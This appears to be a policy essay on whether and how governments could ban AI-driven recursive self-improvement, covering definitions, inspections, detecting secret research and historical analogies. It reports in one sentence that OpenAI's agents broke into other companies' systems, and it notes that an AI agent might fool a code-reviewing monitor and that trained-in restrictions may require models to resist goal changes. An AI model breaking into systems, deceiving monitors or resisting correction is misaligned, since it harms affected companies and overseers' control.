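### No successor designed mainly by AI

A ban on successor systems designed mainly by AI would come closest to covering what people fear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* counts an AI system's changes to its own design, training or code as part of recursive self-improvement if they make it "meaningfully more capable". Regulators would have to decide how much of that work AI may do before it counts as the main designer.

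Suppose a company runs 50 experiments and then trains a new model. AI wrote 90 per cent of the code and proposed 30 of the experiments, but people decided which ones to run. The new model scores 12 points higher on a test than the company's previous model, and 5 of those points come from ideas that AI proposed.

| What the regulator counts | AI's share | Mainly designed by AI? |
| --- | --- | --- |
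| Lines of code | 90% | Yes |
| Experiments proposed | 60% | Yes |
| Improvement in the score | 42% | No |
| Final decisions | 0% | No |

The ban would roughly freeze current practice if officials counted decisions, but would roll it back if they counted code. Credit for the improvement is the most relevant of these measures but also the easiest to dispute, because most gains come from several changes working together. A company near the limit could also pay people to propose routine experiments, which would lower AI's share without slowing the work.

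### Banning the research, whoever does it

Governments could avoid the question of authorship by banning the research itself. Article VIII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts new training methods that would "significantly increase" the capabilities of general-purpose AI or "dramatically reduce" the computation it needs. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on ways to train models outside monitored sites. The words "significantly" and "dramatically" would cause the same kind of dispute as the word "substantial" in the 2026 US policy on dangerous biology. But an inspector who found a forbidden method in a training program would not have to establish whether a person or a machine devised it. The drawback is that the ban would also stop human researchers from doing this work.

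A proposal on Willison's blog would restrict only the company with the top-ranked model. That company could not use the model to develop frontier AI, but everyone else could, on the theory that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. This does not follow, because a rival could use the leader's model to build a better one.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a chance to test a definition on a small scale. The commitment, as Häggström quotes it, applies to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Someone at Anthropic will have to decide whether that covers, for example, fixing a bug in a training program or writing practice problems for the next model. If the company published those decisions after each wait, lawmakers would have real cases to work from.

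### Inspecting known companies

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to help check or secure compliance with a ban on AI research. Many are for companies that governments already know about. Inspectors could work at these companies full-time, as they have at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Companies could register their research plans in advance, which would make it harder to pass off a forbidden experiment as an accident. An AI reviewer could read all of a company's code and report only possible violations, so that inspectors would not see most of the company's trade secrets. But inspectors would need proof that the reviewer had seen all the code, and a clever engineer or AI agent might fool the reviewer.

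Governments have more power over companies than over nuclear-armed states, because a company needs chips, electricity, customers and banks, and its managers can go to prison. Scher guesses that if governments made frontier AI research a crime, total effort would fall to 1 to 10 per cent of its former level. Even if he is right, automation could offset much of the fall. If AI made each remaining researcher ten times as productive, 10 per cent of the old effort would produce as much as before.

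METR's work at Anthropic suggests how much access inspectors would need. Its team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then removed most of the evidence the team found most informative from the published version, to avoid helping other developers. That was reasonable for a company with competitors, and METR could still publish its main conclusions. But a foreign government would have to take those conclusions on trust. Under a treaty, it would probably ask for its own inspectors to see the evidence, and the company would have even more reason to refuse.

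### Finding secret research

Large training runs need many chips and a lot of power, which outsiders can look for, but research on algorithms may need very little of either. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10^21 operations. Eight H100s at full speed could perform that many operations in a day and a half. The draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, so much of the forbidden research could take place on legal equipment.

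However, many methods that work in small models fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually need a large cluster to test its ideas. If governments monitored all the large clusters, they could check each training run for undeclared methods. This may be the most useful check on Scher's list, but it fails if the group has a large secret data centre, which he considers the hardest problem.

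Spies and whistleblowers would have the best chance of finding a secret project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 to people who report financial wrongdoing, and Scher suggests similar rewards, perhaps with asylum for an informant's family. Whistleblowing would be less effective if AI agents did most of the work, because fewer people would know about the project. If each member has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent with 200 members but about 10 per cent with ten.

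Inspectors might also discover a violation only after the new model exists. A nuclear test uses up the bomb, but a model is a file that its owner can copy to other sites before inspectors arrive. If the model were catastrophically dangerous, governments would have to monitor even small clusters that could run it, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a plan for preserving governments' ability to restrain AI.

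Developers could instead try to build the ban into the models. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could reassure other countries about its AI, discusses training each model to refuse to help build a successor unless the successor will keep the same guarantees. Nobody knows how to make such a rule last. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of passing it on intact, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten generations. The models would probably also have to resist changes to their goals, and developers may need to make such changes if something goes wrong.

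Scher warns that governments could use the powers needed to enforce a ban for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The risk is greatest for searches and software that monitors employees, and much smaller for whistleblower rewards.

### What companies could do instead

Stockpile stewardship gave the American weapons laboratories money and interesting work in place of nuclear tests. Whether AI companies would accept a similar bargain is uncertain, but some parts of it already exist.

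Under the ban that Scher describes, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling access to their existing models and would save the cost of developing new ones. Suppose a company earns $60 billion a year from its models, spends $20 billion running them and $35 billion developing replacements, and keeps the remaining $5 billion. If only that company stopped development, its customers would soon leave for a better model. If every company stopped, it might keep its customers and make $40 billion. Investors who had paid for rapid growth might still object. Companies that were behind would object more, because a halt would keep them in second or third place.

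Researchers could move to safety work or help other industries use existing models. Anthropic has moved more than 100 people to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). A company can evidently reassign staff quickly, though it can also move them back.

A government could pay for this work, much as it pays weapons laboratories to study old warheads. But the work would preserve the ability to break the ban even more than studying warheads does. A well-funded AI safety team would already have the chips, models and skills to start building a successor, while a weapon designer with a supercomputer still needs plutonium and a test site to set off a nuclear explosion.

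### Objections to the nuclear and biological comparisons

Some specialists think the history of other technologies is a poor guide to AI. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that nuclear controls depend on a fairly sharp line between civil and military work. A country can run nuclear power stations without making bomb-grade uranium, so a country that makes it arouses suspicion. But the same AI system can help design a medicine or a nerve agent. AI developers are also mostly private. Companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments built two. Once a developer releases a model openly, nobody can withdraw it.

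Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for RAND, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Nuclear controls focused on physical things such as bomb material. Encryption is mostly mathematics and software, and American attempts to control it failed. For about two decades the US government treated strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export, but determined users abroad got them anyway, and American companies probably lost sales. Some standards also allowed deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption, which contributed to security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023.

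Encryption is a good comparison for controlling AI models and methods once they have spread. It is a weaker comparison for stopping a large training run, because writing encryption software did not require thousands of specialised chips. Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can control computing power, and they put the American and Chinese share of the world's supply at more than two-thirds. Their objection is therefore much stronger against a ban on AI research than against a limit on large training runs.

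Vermeer also thinks a moratorium on AI is unlikely to succeed without agreement about the risks. The scientists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 were a small community with similar worries. Even many of the people who signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development ignored it. Concern has grown since Vermeer wrote, especially after OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, but people who consider AI dangerous still disagree about whether to stop building it.

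Another difference is that governments negotiated over nuclear weapons after seeing what happened to Hiroshima, while a ban on self-improving AI would have to come before the disaster it is meant to prevent. This is a serious political obstacle, though people have sometimes acted early in biology. Scientists paused recombinant DNA experiments before the work had hurt anyone, and the US government has stopped funding the creation of mirror organisms, which do not yet exist.

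In *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, McNamara (2024) argues that several arms control methods could help govern AI, despite critics who regard arms control as a distraction from designing new rules. Governments can stigmatise dangerous practices, track AI chips as they track uranium, or take a voluntary step and press rivals to match it. McNamara suggests that the European Union might go first, but it is behind in AI, so its restraint would give the United States and China little reason to respond. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a better test. Voluntary steps would look more promising if OpenAI and Google adopted similar waits than if they used the time to catch up.

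Klyman and Piliero would mostly limit what countries do with AI instead of trying to stop its spread. They cite a Cold War agreement under which the American and Soviet navies warned each other of dangerous manoeuvres, and suggest similar notices before large training runs. These notices would be useful under almost any kind of limit, and governments could probably agree on them much sooner than on a ban. But rules about use offer little protection if a company loses control of a model while still developing it.

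### The Paris Call

In late 2026 there was no international agreement on any of these definitions. The Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety from that November, set no common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

Anthropic has written that a credible pause would need leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. The Paris Call has no common risk limits, so developers cannot use it to determine when to begin. Companies could start defining automated AI research before governments do, by each publishing how it would classify the same 20 or 30 real projects.
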